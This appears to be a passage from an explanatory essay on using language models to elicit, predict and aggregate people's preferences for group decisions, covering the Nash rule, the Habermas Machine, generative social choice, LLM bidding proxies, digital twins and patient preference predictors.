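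Still, a short paragraph and a named favourite were enough to produce matches that many people chose in crowded markets, with much less effort than ranking 50 tasks. *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, an essay on markets in which AI agents act for people, describes newer work by the same researchers with lists of 10 to 100 options. As the lists grew, people's effort levelled off, and written descriptions became more useful by comparison. The essay doesn't report how often people chose the model's matches. The newer work is probably *Taste-as-Program*, which *Benjamin Manning Resume* lists as a project in progress by all three researchers.

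The essay also describes a simulation of customers looking for contractors. Most of the benefit came from the language model getting more out of free text than a rule-based program could, and follow-up questions added little. The essay acknowledges that the prompts may explain this. If the result holds for real people, an organiser with little time could first ask people for a written paragraph, then ask questions only about what it leaves unclear.

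### Letting people's choices correct the estimate

*Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) combines an interview with later choices to help people find a home to rent. A language model first asks what the person wants. It then lists their limits, such as the highest rent and longest commute they would accept, and estimates how much each feature matters to them.

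Eichelbeck and colleagues tried two kinds of estimate. In one, the model gave each feature a weight. In the other, the model only ranked the features by importance, and a program drew each weight at random from a range centred on zero, with wider ranges for more important features. The ranking therefore affected how much a feature could matter, but not whether the person liked it. This method adapts the OPEN system of Handa and colleagues.

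The program uses these weights to simulate choices between homes, which give the statistical model a first estimate of the person's tastes. The person then makes real choices between pairs of homes, and the statistical model updates its estimate after each one, using the formula with Φ given above. If the interviewer has misjudged how much someone cares about a balcony, a few real choices can correct the estimate.

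Predictions were worse when the language model set the weights directly than when everybody was given the same starting weights. Eichelbeck and colleagues report that using the model only to rank the features made predictions of pairwise choices 25% more accurate on average than letting it set the weights. The users were simulated, so real people may differ. Still, the result suggests asking a model which things matter more to a person, and using the person's choices to find out how much more. It also suggests testing any conversion by checking whether the model's numbers predict people's choices better than giving everybody the same numbers would.

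The method for choosing the next pair of homes would need to change for a collective decision. It favours pairs in which the better home is likely to be very good, which suits someone who needs only one home. The Nash rule is most sensitive to low utilities, so the organiser would learn more from questions about options that someone can barely accept.

Auctions of several goods at once raise a similar problem, because bidders may want some items only in combination with others. Classical methods ask bidders one question after another, which can be too tiring in practice. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* proposes letting bidders describe what they want in ordinary language to a proxy that combines a language model with one of these methods.

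### Emphatic and reserved speakers

Some people put everything strongly, and others rarely do. Suppose Ana had said "I can't stand the idea" about tailored advice just because that is how she talks. Her true utility would still be 0.25, but a model might record 0.05. The Nash product for tailored advice would then fall from 0.25 to 0.05, and general information would win. Under this rule, strong language about a disliked option can work almost like a veto, even if the speaker doesn't intend one. A reserved person with the same preferences would have much less influence.

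Rusak and colleagues didn't compare emphatic writers with reserved ones, so their results don't show how well a model allows for the difference. The same words can also vary in strength between groups. "Quite good" is often faint praise in Britain but usually a real compliment in the United States. A model may also strengthen or soften a statement when translating it. If a group speaks several languages, the organiser could have the model convert each statement to a number twice, once from the original and once from a translation, and check with the speaker if the numbers differ enough to matter.

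Answers to a lottery question depend less on a person's style, since 25 winning tickets out of 100 are the same in any language. Even one answer per person can help. If Ana says she could live with tailored advice and then puts it at 0.25, the model has a rough number for what she means by "I could live with it". Researchers on linguistic scales (ordered sets of terms such as "negative", "neutral" and "positive") have a formal version of this idea, which gives each person their own numerical meaning for each term. In *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions*, Herrera-Poyatos, Zuheros and colleagues (2026) mention that it could also correct the biases of particular language models, though they didn't try it.

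### Coarse scales and ties

People and models find a short list of terms easier to use than a scale from 0 to 1, but the list hides differences. Suppose the organiser of Ana's group records every view as "unacceptable" (0), "acceptable" (0.5) or "welcome" (1), whichever is closest to the true utility. Ana's 0.25 for tailored advice is halfway between the first two terms, so the organiser could record it as either.

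| Rule for medical questions | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Nash product | True product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| General information | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.21 |
| Tailored advice, rounded up | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Tailored advice, rounded down | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

Tailored advice wins by a wide margin if Ana's number goes up, but refusal wins if it goes down, even though refusal has the lowest true product of the three. Ben values general information at 0.6 and refusal at 0.3, but the scale also makes him appear to find them equally good.

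Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues studied the effect of rounding on 474 reviews of four London restaurants and 600 reviews of twelve restaurants in Madrid. Language models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card read each review ten times, choosing one of five terms each time. The researchers combined the results, first across the ten readings and then across reviews. When they rounded to the nearest term at every stage, at most two overall scores remained, so most of the restaurants were tied.

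They avoided this by keeping the average unchanged and noting how far it was from the nearest term. If "positive" is number 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, an average of 3.4 becomes "positive, plus 0.4". An earlier study had placed all four London restaurants within "positive", so only these remainders could separate them. Other systems record which terms someone hesitates between. That would suit Ana's sentence, which lies between "acceptable" and "unwelcome".

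Even with finer numbers, no restaurant was clearly the best once Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues allowed for uncertainty, and the reviewers' own star ratings didn't identify a clear winner either. The winner's lead depended far more on which reviewers were in the sample than on variation between a model's readings, which contributed at most 4.3% as much variance when the model read each review ten times. Ana, Ben and Chloe are the whole group, not a sample, so the model's errors matter more for them. Repeated readings would reduce the random part of those errors but wouldn't help if the model misunderstood Ana the same way every time.

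### Rescaling each person's numbers

A common remedy for differences in style is to stretch each person's scores to the same range:

utility = (score − score for no assistant) / (score for favourite − score for no assistant)

Suppose a model reads Ana's reserved comments and gives 0.7 to refusal, 0.5 to general information, 0.4 to tailored advice and 0.3 to no assistant. The formula turns these scores into 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, which are her true utilities. It works here because she understates all her preferences in the same proportion. If she were polite only about things she disliked, the model might give tailored advice 0.4 when it would have given 0.32 had she spoken plainly. The formula would still produce 0.25, but her true utility would be 0.05.

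Only the subtraction matters for the Nash rule, because rescaling a person's numbers doesn't change which option has the highest product. The division matters for a utilitarian sum, where it makes everyone's favourite option count equally.

Under the Nash rule, it would be a mistake to rescale numbers as statisticians often do, by subtracting each person's average and dividing by the spread of their scores. Zero would then be the person's average score instead of the disagreement point, and options they liked less than average would get negative numbers. If two people both liked an option less than average, the product of their numbers would be positive, as though both had gained.

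Stretching also magnifies errors. If the model's scores for a very reserved person run only from 0.48 to 0.52, an error of 0.01 becomes an error of 0.25 after rescaling. When someone's scores are that close together, asking them to choose between a few options is safer than stretching the scores.

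## Predicting a participant's view of options they were never asked about

The people who described their taste in tasks to Rusak and colleagues could see all 50 tasks. A group writing a rule has no such list, because most of the texts it could adopt haven't been written yet. If a rule for medical questions had ten clauses, and the group could keep or drop each one, there would be 1,024 versions even without any changes in wording. Auctions have the same problem, since six goods make 64 possible bundles and 20 goods make over a million.

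Each person can judge only a few of these options. A language model can write many new texts quickly and predict what each person would think of them from what that person has already said. An aggregation rule then uses the predictions to choose a winner, which may be the only text people see.

### Predicting agreement with a draft

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built an early system of this kind using Chinchilla, a DeepMind model that is now several generations old. They put people in the UK into groups of four or five and asked them political questions, such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. The system worked as follows:

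1. Each member had up to five minutes to write an opinion.
2. A language model read the opinions and wrote 16 drafts of a statement the group might agree on.
3. A second model, called a reward model, read one member's opinion and one draft, and gave a score for how much that member would agree. It did this for every member and every draft.
4. A welfare function combined the scores for each draft into one number, and the group saw the draft with the highest.

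The members then rated their agreement on a scale from 1 to 7. The welfare function was

W = ((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

where *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the predicted scores of the *n* members and α is the degree of aversion to inequality. At α = 0, the formula gives the mean. At α = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, the nth root of the product takes its place, so drafts come out in the same order as under the Nash product. As α grows without limit, the result approaches the lowest score in the group.

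Most of the tests used the mean. To see what the predictions added, Bakker and colleagues compared the system with a version that wrote drafts the same way but showed people a single draft without scoring any. On questions that had divided a group at the start, the full system produced a draft that everyone at least somewhat agreed with in 40.8% of rounds. The version without predictions did so in 31.9%, so good writing accounted for most of the success.

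In 65% of comparisons, members also preferred the best of three drafts to the best opinion written by another member. This was a fairly easy test, because the other members had stated their own views without looking for a compromise. A more telling test was to leave out some members' opinions without saying so. Those members agreed with the drafts about half a point less than the others did, but rated the writing almost the same. The drafts therefore reflected what particular members had written and didn't just appeal to everyone.

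The system did not always choose a statement that everyone in the group agreed with. When one group discussed a ban on smoking at home, three of the four members opposed the ban. The system chose a statement against the ban, and the fourth member, who wanted smoking banned everywhere, somewhat disagreed with it.

Bakker and colleagues also ran the system with the mean, the product and the lowest score, and found no reliable difference in how people rated the results. They suggest that the mean already raised the agreement of the strongest dissenters. The reward model's training may also have contributed. The model learned from pairs of drafts which one a person had rated higher, which determines only the differences between that person's scores. Adding 5 to all of Ana's scores would fit the training data equally well and wouldn't change which draft has the highest mean, but it could change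 which has the highest product. The Nash rule would therefore also need a score for the disagreement point, to use as zero.

### An error about Ana

Suppose a model drafts two new rules for Ana, Ben and Chloe. The "switch" draft gives everyone general information, and gives tailored advice only to members who turn it on. The "warning" draft gives everyone tailored advice with a reminder to see a doctor. The first two rows of the table show the members' true utilities. In the third row, the model estimates Ana's utility for the warning draft as 0.35 instead of 0.30.

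| Draft | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Mean | Nash product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.717 | 0.306 | 0.40 |
| Warning | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.733 | 0.271 | 0.30 |
| Warning, as predicted | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.750 | 0.316 | 0.35 |

The switch draft should win under the Nash rule, but the error makes the warning draft win instead. Any prediction above 0.34 for Ana would have this effect. The same error about Ben or Chloe, whose utilities are higher, would not have changed the winner.

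A model could easily interpret Ana's distrust of medical software as a worry about errors, which a reminder to see a doctor might ease, when she mainly objects to the assistant discussing medicine at all.

Choosing the draft with the highest predicted welfare also favours drafts that the model has overrated. If 16 drafts were equally good and the errors in their predicted welfare were independent and normally distributed, the winner's predicted welfare would be too high by about 1.8 standard deviations of those errors on average. An organiser therefore shouldn't present the winner's predicted support as a poll result.

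### The Habermas Machine's simulated election

Several of the same researchers later built the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. It also starts with written opinions, but combines the predictions by voting. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), a language model writes 16 drafts and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares options two at a time, then picks the winning draft. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) calls this a simulated election.

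The machine produces four winners in this way. The members rank those four themselves, and the Schulze method again picks one. Members then write criticisms of the winning statement, and the machine uses these criticisms to produce revised statements.

Rankings avoid the missing-zero problem because the machine never has to compare one person's score with another's. But Ben and Chloe both slightly prefer the warning draft to the switch draft, so they would outvote Ana however much she disliked the warning draft. With rankings, then, the error in the table doesn't affect the result.

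Having members vote on the last four drafts limits the damage from bad predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that Ana would like a draft, she can rank it last. But the simulated elections have already eliminated 60 of the 64 drafts, and she can't vote for any of those. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) draws attention to this difference between inferring people's preferences over statements and asking for them.

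Predictions based on an opinion also depend on how much the person knew when they wrote it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) says that the machine doesn't inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. If Ana would change her mind after learning how the assistant checks for clashes between medicines, her first opinion wouldn't show that. She could give her new view in the round of criticism, but only on the winning statement.

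*Habermolt* (2026) reports that people in a large UK study preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) gives the share as more than 56%. This modest lead reflects the whole procedure, including the writing and the members' own votes, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the predicted rankings were.

Later work has questioned both the voting rule and the aim. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* proposes rules, such as Vote by Veto, that let each group of voters block a share of the options roughly in proportion to its size. A minority could then stop a draft it strongly disliked. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's 2025 argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. *Habermolt* points out that people still have to read, write and return as the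 discussion develops. It would delegate this work to AI representatives, similar to the digital representatives that other researchers train for absent members.

### Several statements instead of one

When a population is deeply divided, a single statement that everyone can accept may have little content. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) instead have a model write several statements, each representing an equal share of the people. They separate the task of writing a statement from the task of predicting how each person would rate it. This lets them prove what the procedure would achieve if a model did both perfectly, then measure how well a real model does them.

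With 100 people and five statements, the procedure goes like this:

1. Write a statement that 20 people would rate as highly as possible. More exactly, of all possible statements, it should have the highest 20th-best rating.
2. Assign it to the 20 people who would rate it highest, and set them aside.
3. Do the same for the remaining 80 people, and continue until everyone has a statement.

If the writing and the predictions are perfect, the result satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. For example, if 20 or more people would all rate some possible statement "excellently" or better, at least one of them is assigned a statement they would rate "excellently" or better. The same holds for every other rating level, and in general for any group of at least *n*/*k* people, where *n* is the number of people and *k* the number of statements. The condition covers all the statements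 anyone could write, including those nobody has thought of.

This is because all 20 members of such a group are still available when the procedure assigns a statement to the first of them, so a statement exists that 20 of the remaining people would rate "excellently" or better. The procedure must therefore choose a statement that 20 of the remaining people would rate at least that highly, and assign it to them. Those 20 include the group's first member, so at least one person in the group gets a statement they rate "excellently" or better.

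The procedure needs only the order of the rating levels, not the size of the gaps between them. But it compares different people's ratings, so "excellently" has to mean much the same to everyone.

In the current version of the paper, Fish and colleagues tested the procedure on opinions about abortion, using GPT-4o. They asked 100 US residents several open questions and had them rate five example statements from 0 to 6 and explain their ratings. To predict a person's rating of each statement, the model was given their answers and their ratings of the other four. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two actual ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, and about as often when both ratings came from the same person.

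That is accurate enough to be useful, but an error of 0.93 points is about 0.16 of the length of the scale, and an error of 0.04 in estimating Ana's utility was enough to change her group's decision. The comparison is rough because agreement ratings aren't lottery utilities.

Fish and colleagues then had the procedure write five statements and showed them to 100 new people. They matched each statement with 20 people to make the average rating as high as possible. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". For comparison, they also gave GPT-4o all the original answers and asked it for five representative statements. These did nearly as well, with 78 people giving theirs one of the top two ratings.

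This test shows that the five statements covered the range of opinion well, but it didn't check whether the model had judged individuals correctly. The matching used the new people's own ratings, and the original participants never rated the statements written from their answers.

### What prediction errors do to the guarantee

The proof above assumes perfect predictions. A sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), derives a weaker guarantee for predictions that are wrong by up to β points. If all members of a sufficiently large group would rate some statement at level θ, at least one of them gets a statement that they would rate at θ − 2β or higher.

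The error counts twice because it can affect two predictions. The predicted rating of the statement the group wants may be too low by β, so the procedure may choose another statement with a predicted rating of θ − β. That prediction may in turn be too high by β, in which case the chosen statement's true rating is only θ − 2β. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee more with equally inaccurate predictions.

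On a scale from 0 to 6, if every prediction is within one point, a group that could have had a 6 is guaranteed only that at least one member gets a 4 or higher. If some predictions are off by three points, the guarantee adds nothing, because everyone gets at least a 0 anyway. β has to cover the worst prediction for any person and any statement, so the average error of 0.93 can't be used in its place. Errors in writing the statements also weaken the guarantee. If the model finds statements with only 80% of the support that the best ones would have, a group must be 25% larger for the guarantee to apply.

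These are worst cases, so Boehmer and colleagues also simulated groups of 60 people with random errors. Without errors, their main procedure satisfied the original condition in all 100 trials. When predictions were off by up to one point and the writing had similarly small errors, the procedure violated the condition in 45 trials. With errors twice as large, it violated it in all 100. The smaller errors lowered average utility by 0.23 and utility at the tenth percentile by 0.53, so people whom the procedure already served badly lost more than twice as much as the average person.

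The sequel also includes a practical version called PROSE, which needs only a piece of text from each person and a word limit for the whole set of statements, with larger groups getting more of the words. While building it, Boehmer and colleagues noticed that language models tend to rate short, generic statements too favourably, so they added a second score for how many of a person's specific points a statement contained. Without such a score, a group could end up with a bland text that the model wrongly predicts everyone will like.

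Boehmer and colleagues tried PROSE on patients' reviews of medicines and on suggestions from residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and it scored higher than four simpler methods in every case. But GPT-4o did the scoring, not the people who had written the texts. To keep the test from favouring PROSE, they scored the results with a different and more expensive prompt than the one PROSE uses, and they report that the two prompts' ratings correlated relatively weakly. This makes the test less circular, but it also suggests that at least one of the prompts often misjudges what people think.

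### Guessing what a bundle is worth

In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang and colleagues designed bidding proxies that can each ask their bidder what a particular bundle is worth, or whether the bidder would rather have a different one at the current prices.

The auctioneer finds the allocation with the highest total value according to the proxies' bids, sets prices and asks whether everyone is satisfied. If someone isn't, their proxy revises its bid and the auctioneer tries again. The auction thus aggregates preferences by adding up their dollar values.

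A classical proxy bids only on bundles the bidder has valued. In the more ambitious designs, a language model also estimates the value of every other bundle from the conversation, and the proxy multiplies the estimate by 0.75 before bidding. Huang and colleagues chose this discount because overestimates are especially harmful in an auction. They can push up the price of a bundle that the bidder might otherwise have won, or make the bidder pay more for a bundle than it is worth to them.

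The best design also began with one open question about what the bidder wanted. It reached 75% of the highest possible total value after two exchanges with each bidder, compared with four without the open question and ten for the classical proxy. The claim that the new proxies need up to five times fewer questions comes from comparing two exchanges with ten. A design in which the language model chose the questions but didn't estimate any values did no better than the classical proxy, so most of the saving came from estimating the values of bundles nobody had asked about.

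Estimates were less useful for learning a bidder's values exactly. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid that switched to the classical method after ten rounds and gradually reduced the weight of its estimates. The hybrid came close to the bidder's true values sooner than the classical proxy did, but took about ten more exchanges to learn them exactly.

GPT-4o mini simulated all 27 bidders in these auctions, and the proxies used the same language model. Another model gave similar estimates of what the simulated bidders would pay, so their values weren't peculiar to one system. But each bidder was based on a written description, revised by a language model for consistency, that gave prices for some bundles and a method for valuing the rest. Real bidders are unlikely to be so orderly. Huang and colleagues also assumed that bidders answer truthfully, so they didn't address bidders who misreport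 their values to a proxy.

The discount of 0.75 wouldn't suit the Nash rule. If an organiser applied it to all three members' predicted utilities for the switch draft, the product would fall from 0.306 to 0.129. The original rule of tailored advice, for which the members gave their own utilities, would then win with 0.25, although the switch draft is better.

### What real people have judged

| System | What the model predicts | How the system combines predictions | What real people judged |
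|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues | A score for agreement | Welfare function, mostly the mean | Statements based on their own opinions |
| Habermas Machine | A ranking of drafts | Schulze method | The last four drafts, by the members themselves |
| Fish and colleagues | A rating from 0 to 6 | Equal groups, each with a statement | Five example statements, and the final set by new people |
| Boehmer and colleagues | A rating from 1 to 6 | Groups with a share of the word limit | Nothing |
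| *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* | A value in dollars | Highest total value | Nothing |

Bakker and colleagues have the best evidence that people like what such a system selects, because the members whose opinions it used also rated the result. In a separate check, their reward model was better than simple rules, such as always choosing the longer draft, at predicting which of two drafts a person would prefer. Fish and colleagues give the most informative figures on the accuracy of individual predictions, though these come from 100 people and a single topic.

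How strongly someone agrees with a statement is also different from how much they care about it. Ana might strongly agree with a sentence about the assistant's tone and still be quite willing to give it up. All the tests with real people concern agreement or rankings. The auction proxies estimate how much more a bidder values one option than another, but nobody has compared these estimates with a real bidder's values.

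A final check by the people concerned would catch some of these errors. Fish and colleagues propose letting participants vote on the finished statements alongside statements they wrote themselves. The finished set would be adopted only if no sufficiently large group would have been better represented by one of the participants' own statements. Ana's group could simply ask her about the two leading drafts. If she were offered a choice between the warning draft and a draw with a 34 in 100 chance of her favourite rule, she would take the draw. Her utility for the warning draft is therefore below 0.34, and if the other numbers are right, the switch draft wins.

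## Standing in for an absent person who has left a record

The organiser can settle a doubtful prediction about Ana by asking her one more question, but can't ask Chloe, who took no part. If Chloe has left a record, such as an interview, old survey answers, messages or earlier decisions, a stand-in could use it to answer for her.

Two common ways to build such a stand-in are to put the record in a model's prompt along with the question, and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

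### When a stand-in is good enough

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, ask what a stand-in has to get right. They describe a collective decision as a series of steps. At each step, participants respond to the situation so far, and a mechanism turns their responses into the next situation. The last situation is the outcome, and each participant's payoff from it depends on their preferences. A digital representative, their name for a stand-in, takes over some or all of one person's responses.

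One could require a perfect copy, which would respond to every situation with the same words as the person, equally often. Jarrett and colleagues argue that this asks too much, because spelling and tone rarely affect a decision. Comparing single responses can also miss something, since small differences at each step can add up over several rounds. They therefore compare outcomes:

deviation = largest difference between expected payoffs with the person and expected payoffs with the stand-in

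"Largest" covers all the mechanisms and payoffs under consideration, so a stand-in has to work under every rule the group might use. A perfect copy has a deviation of zero. Jarrett and colleagues prove that other stand-ins can also reach zero if some part of what people say doesn't affect the payoffs.

Even a poor stand-in may lead to the right choice in a single decision. Multiplying Ana's and Ben's utilities gives 0.3 for refusal, 0.3 for general information and 0.25 for tailored advice. If Chloe's stand-in correctly gives tailored advice 1, that rule wins as long as the other two get less than 0.83. The stand-in could give general information 0.2 instead of her true 0.7 without changing the decision. But if Ana's utility for tailored advice were 0.20, general information should win by 0.21 to 0.20, and the same stand-in would make it lose. One correct decision is therefore little evidence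 that a stand-in represents someone well.

### Digital representatives in a search for consensus

Jarrett and colleagues trained their representatives on data from the Habermas Machine. The data came from 2,290 people in the UK, who held 1,662 discussions in groups of three to five.

The representative wrote only a participant's criticism of the group's draft statement, and the machine then used that criticism to revise the draft. The representative's prompt contained the question, the draft and the participant's opinion on that question, so the person wasn't entirely absent. It also contained the participant's opinions and criticisms on other questions from the same session. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Chinchilla, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to predict the participants' real criticisms. They held out 462 people, and the questions those people had discussed, for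 testing.

In one discussion of a wealth tax, a participant agreed with the tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people away. The larger fine-tuned model generated the same point, while the smaller one generated only general agreement. Adding the person's opinions and criticisms on other questions to the prompt helped most. Adding a demographic profile as well helped little, and models given only the profile instead did much worse.

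To test the effect on the outcome, Jarrett and colleagues replaced either one participant's criticism or everyone's with criticisms written by models, then had the machine revise the draft again. Predicted agreement with the revised statement fell significantly when the models had not been fine-tuned, but fell little or not at all when they had.

However, these agreement scores came from a reward model, so they don't show what the participants would have thought of the new statements. The Habermas Machine also tended to ignore criticisms that differed from the rest, so it was harder to tell a good representative from a bad one when the researchers replaced only one person's criticism than when they replaced the whole group's. Even a bad representative can match the outcome when the procedure ignores the person's criticism, so a harder test would use cases in which the person's own words had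 changed the outcome.

Jarrett and colleagues intend their representatives for simulating decision procedures and improving them, and don't advocate using them in place of accountable people.

### Two-hour interviews with a thousand people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, collected far more material about each person. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, covering their life stories and views on society. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

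The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model from Anthropic. Its prompt contained a person's transcript, their survey answers or both, but not the answers it had to predict. The researchers also removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The table shows how often the predictions matched people's answers to the remaining 150 core questions.

| Basis for the prediction | Matching answers | Relative to test-retest agreement | Share of the gap closed |
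|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic description | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The relative figure is higher than the raw one because it is the raw figure divided by test-retest agreement. People repeated only 79.5% of their own answers, so a model can't reasonably be expected to match all of them, and 69.4% is 87% of 79.5%. But the division also raises the scores of methods that use no information about the individual. Giving everyone the most common answer already has a relative accuracy of 75%. The last column shows how far each method gets from that baseline to people's own consistency, and the interview gets halfway.

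A shorter interview might do almost as well. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

The economic games come closer to measuring preference intensity, because players had to give up money to get what they wanted. The records didn't help predict what players chose. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from the interview and survey answers were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for assuming that everyone made the average choice. People's own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions. So a long record of what Chloe says about generosity may not be enough to predict how much she would give.

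Three of the study's authors founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour. They report that they designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before founding the company, but made the revisions afterwards.

### Digital twins: high accuracy, weak correlation

Researchers often call a stand-in of this kind a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that every twin is incomplete, because no set of data fully captures a person. For *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), 2,058 people in the US answered 500 questions over four sessions, which took an average of 2.42 hours in total. The topics included personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. Twins that used these records predicted answers outside them with 72% accuracy, or 88% relative to how consistently people answered the same questions twice.

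Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that this first test didn't compare the twins with simpler methods. They therefore invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and gave the twins the same questions.

Accuracy in these studies measured how close a twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the twin was off by a sixth of the scale and scored 0.833. For each of the 164 outcomes, Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. It is high if people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers than other twins.

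| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, with the model's own answers | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it looks, because random answers get 0.629. Using the full record instead of only the demographic facts improved accuracy by almost nothing. It raised the correlation, but only to about 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

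High accuracy can coexist with weak correlation because most people give fairly similar answers to many questions. Suppose 90 of 100 people have a utility of 0.9 for tailored advice, and the other ten have a utility of 0.1. A model that predicts 0.9 for everybody has an accuracy of 0.92, but its predictions don't distinguish between people. All its errors fall on the ten people who like tailored advice least. Under the Nash rule, each of those errors multiplies the product of utilities for tailored advice by nine.

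The correlation can also improve without any gain in accuracy. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Predictions of 3 and 3 are each off by one point, and so are predictions of 3 and 5, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. An organiser who wants utilities needs the right numbers as well as the right order, so neither correlation nor accuracy is enough by itself.

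Park and colleagues probably got better results partly because the General Social Survey covers subjects such as religion, family and politics, which also come up in a life story. The transcripts contained explicit answers to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about many things that the records barely covered. A better language model may also help, but Peng and colleagues tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1, which they had started with.

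When given both a person's interview and their survey answers, Park and colleagues' model agreed with that person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation of no particular person 64% of the time. When given only demographics, it agreed more with the generic simulation (75%) than with the person (61%). A detailed record can therefore make a stand-in resemble an individual, at least on subjects the record covers.

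Twins can also be wrong in a consistent direction. The twins in Peng and colleagues' studies accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than their human counterparts and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. A twin of Ana might understate her distrust of medical software. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, so a group that relied on twins could represent some of its absent members worse than others.

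### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient can no longer make decisions and has left no instructions. They usually ask a surrogate, often a close relative, what the patient would have wanted. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) discusses 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time.

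Surrogates chosen by the patient predicted the patient's wishes no better than next of kin did, and discussing those wishes beforehand didn't help either. But the evidence on such discussions is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with considerably better predictions, while *I Wish I Knew*, on older couples, concludes that planning ahead doesn't easily improve predictions.

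As with twins, high agreement can hide poor knowledge of the individual. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 patients and their surrogates about a hypothetical stroke. In one scenario, 195 patients wanted a clot-dissolving drug, and surrogates were right about 96% of patients. But surrogates identified only one of the five patients who didn't want the drug. Across the study's four scenarios, agreement averaged 76.5%, but kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was never above 0.18.

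Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that ignored who the patient was. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because many of these scenarios were easier than the rest.

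That result suggested a patient preference predictor, a program that would estimate a patient's wishes from those of similar people. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* credits the formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. Critics objected that a patient's age, religion or education is the wrong kind of reason for a decision about that patient's life.

### A predictor for one particular patient

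*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes fine-tuning a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, medical records, earlier treatment decisions and answers to questions about hypothetical treatments. The model would estimate which treatment the patient would want, how strongly they would want it, and how much they would want their family to be involved. Surrogates could then use these estimates to help them make the decision.

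One objection is that a machine can't appreciate the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that people don't demand this of relatives. If a daughter correctly reports what her father wanted, doctors can respect his wishes even if she never understood them. Another is that patients may care how others work out their wishes, and may not want a program to search their social media posts. Earp and colleagues would let people choose the sources in advance or refuse the predictor altogether.

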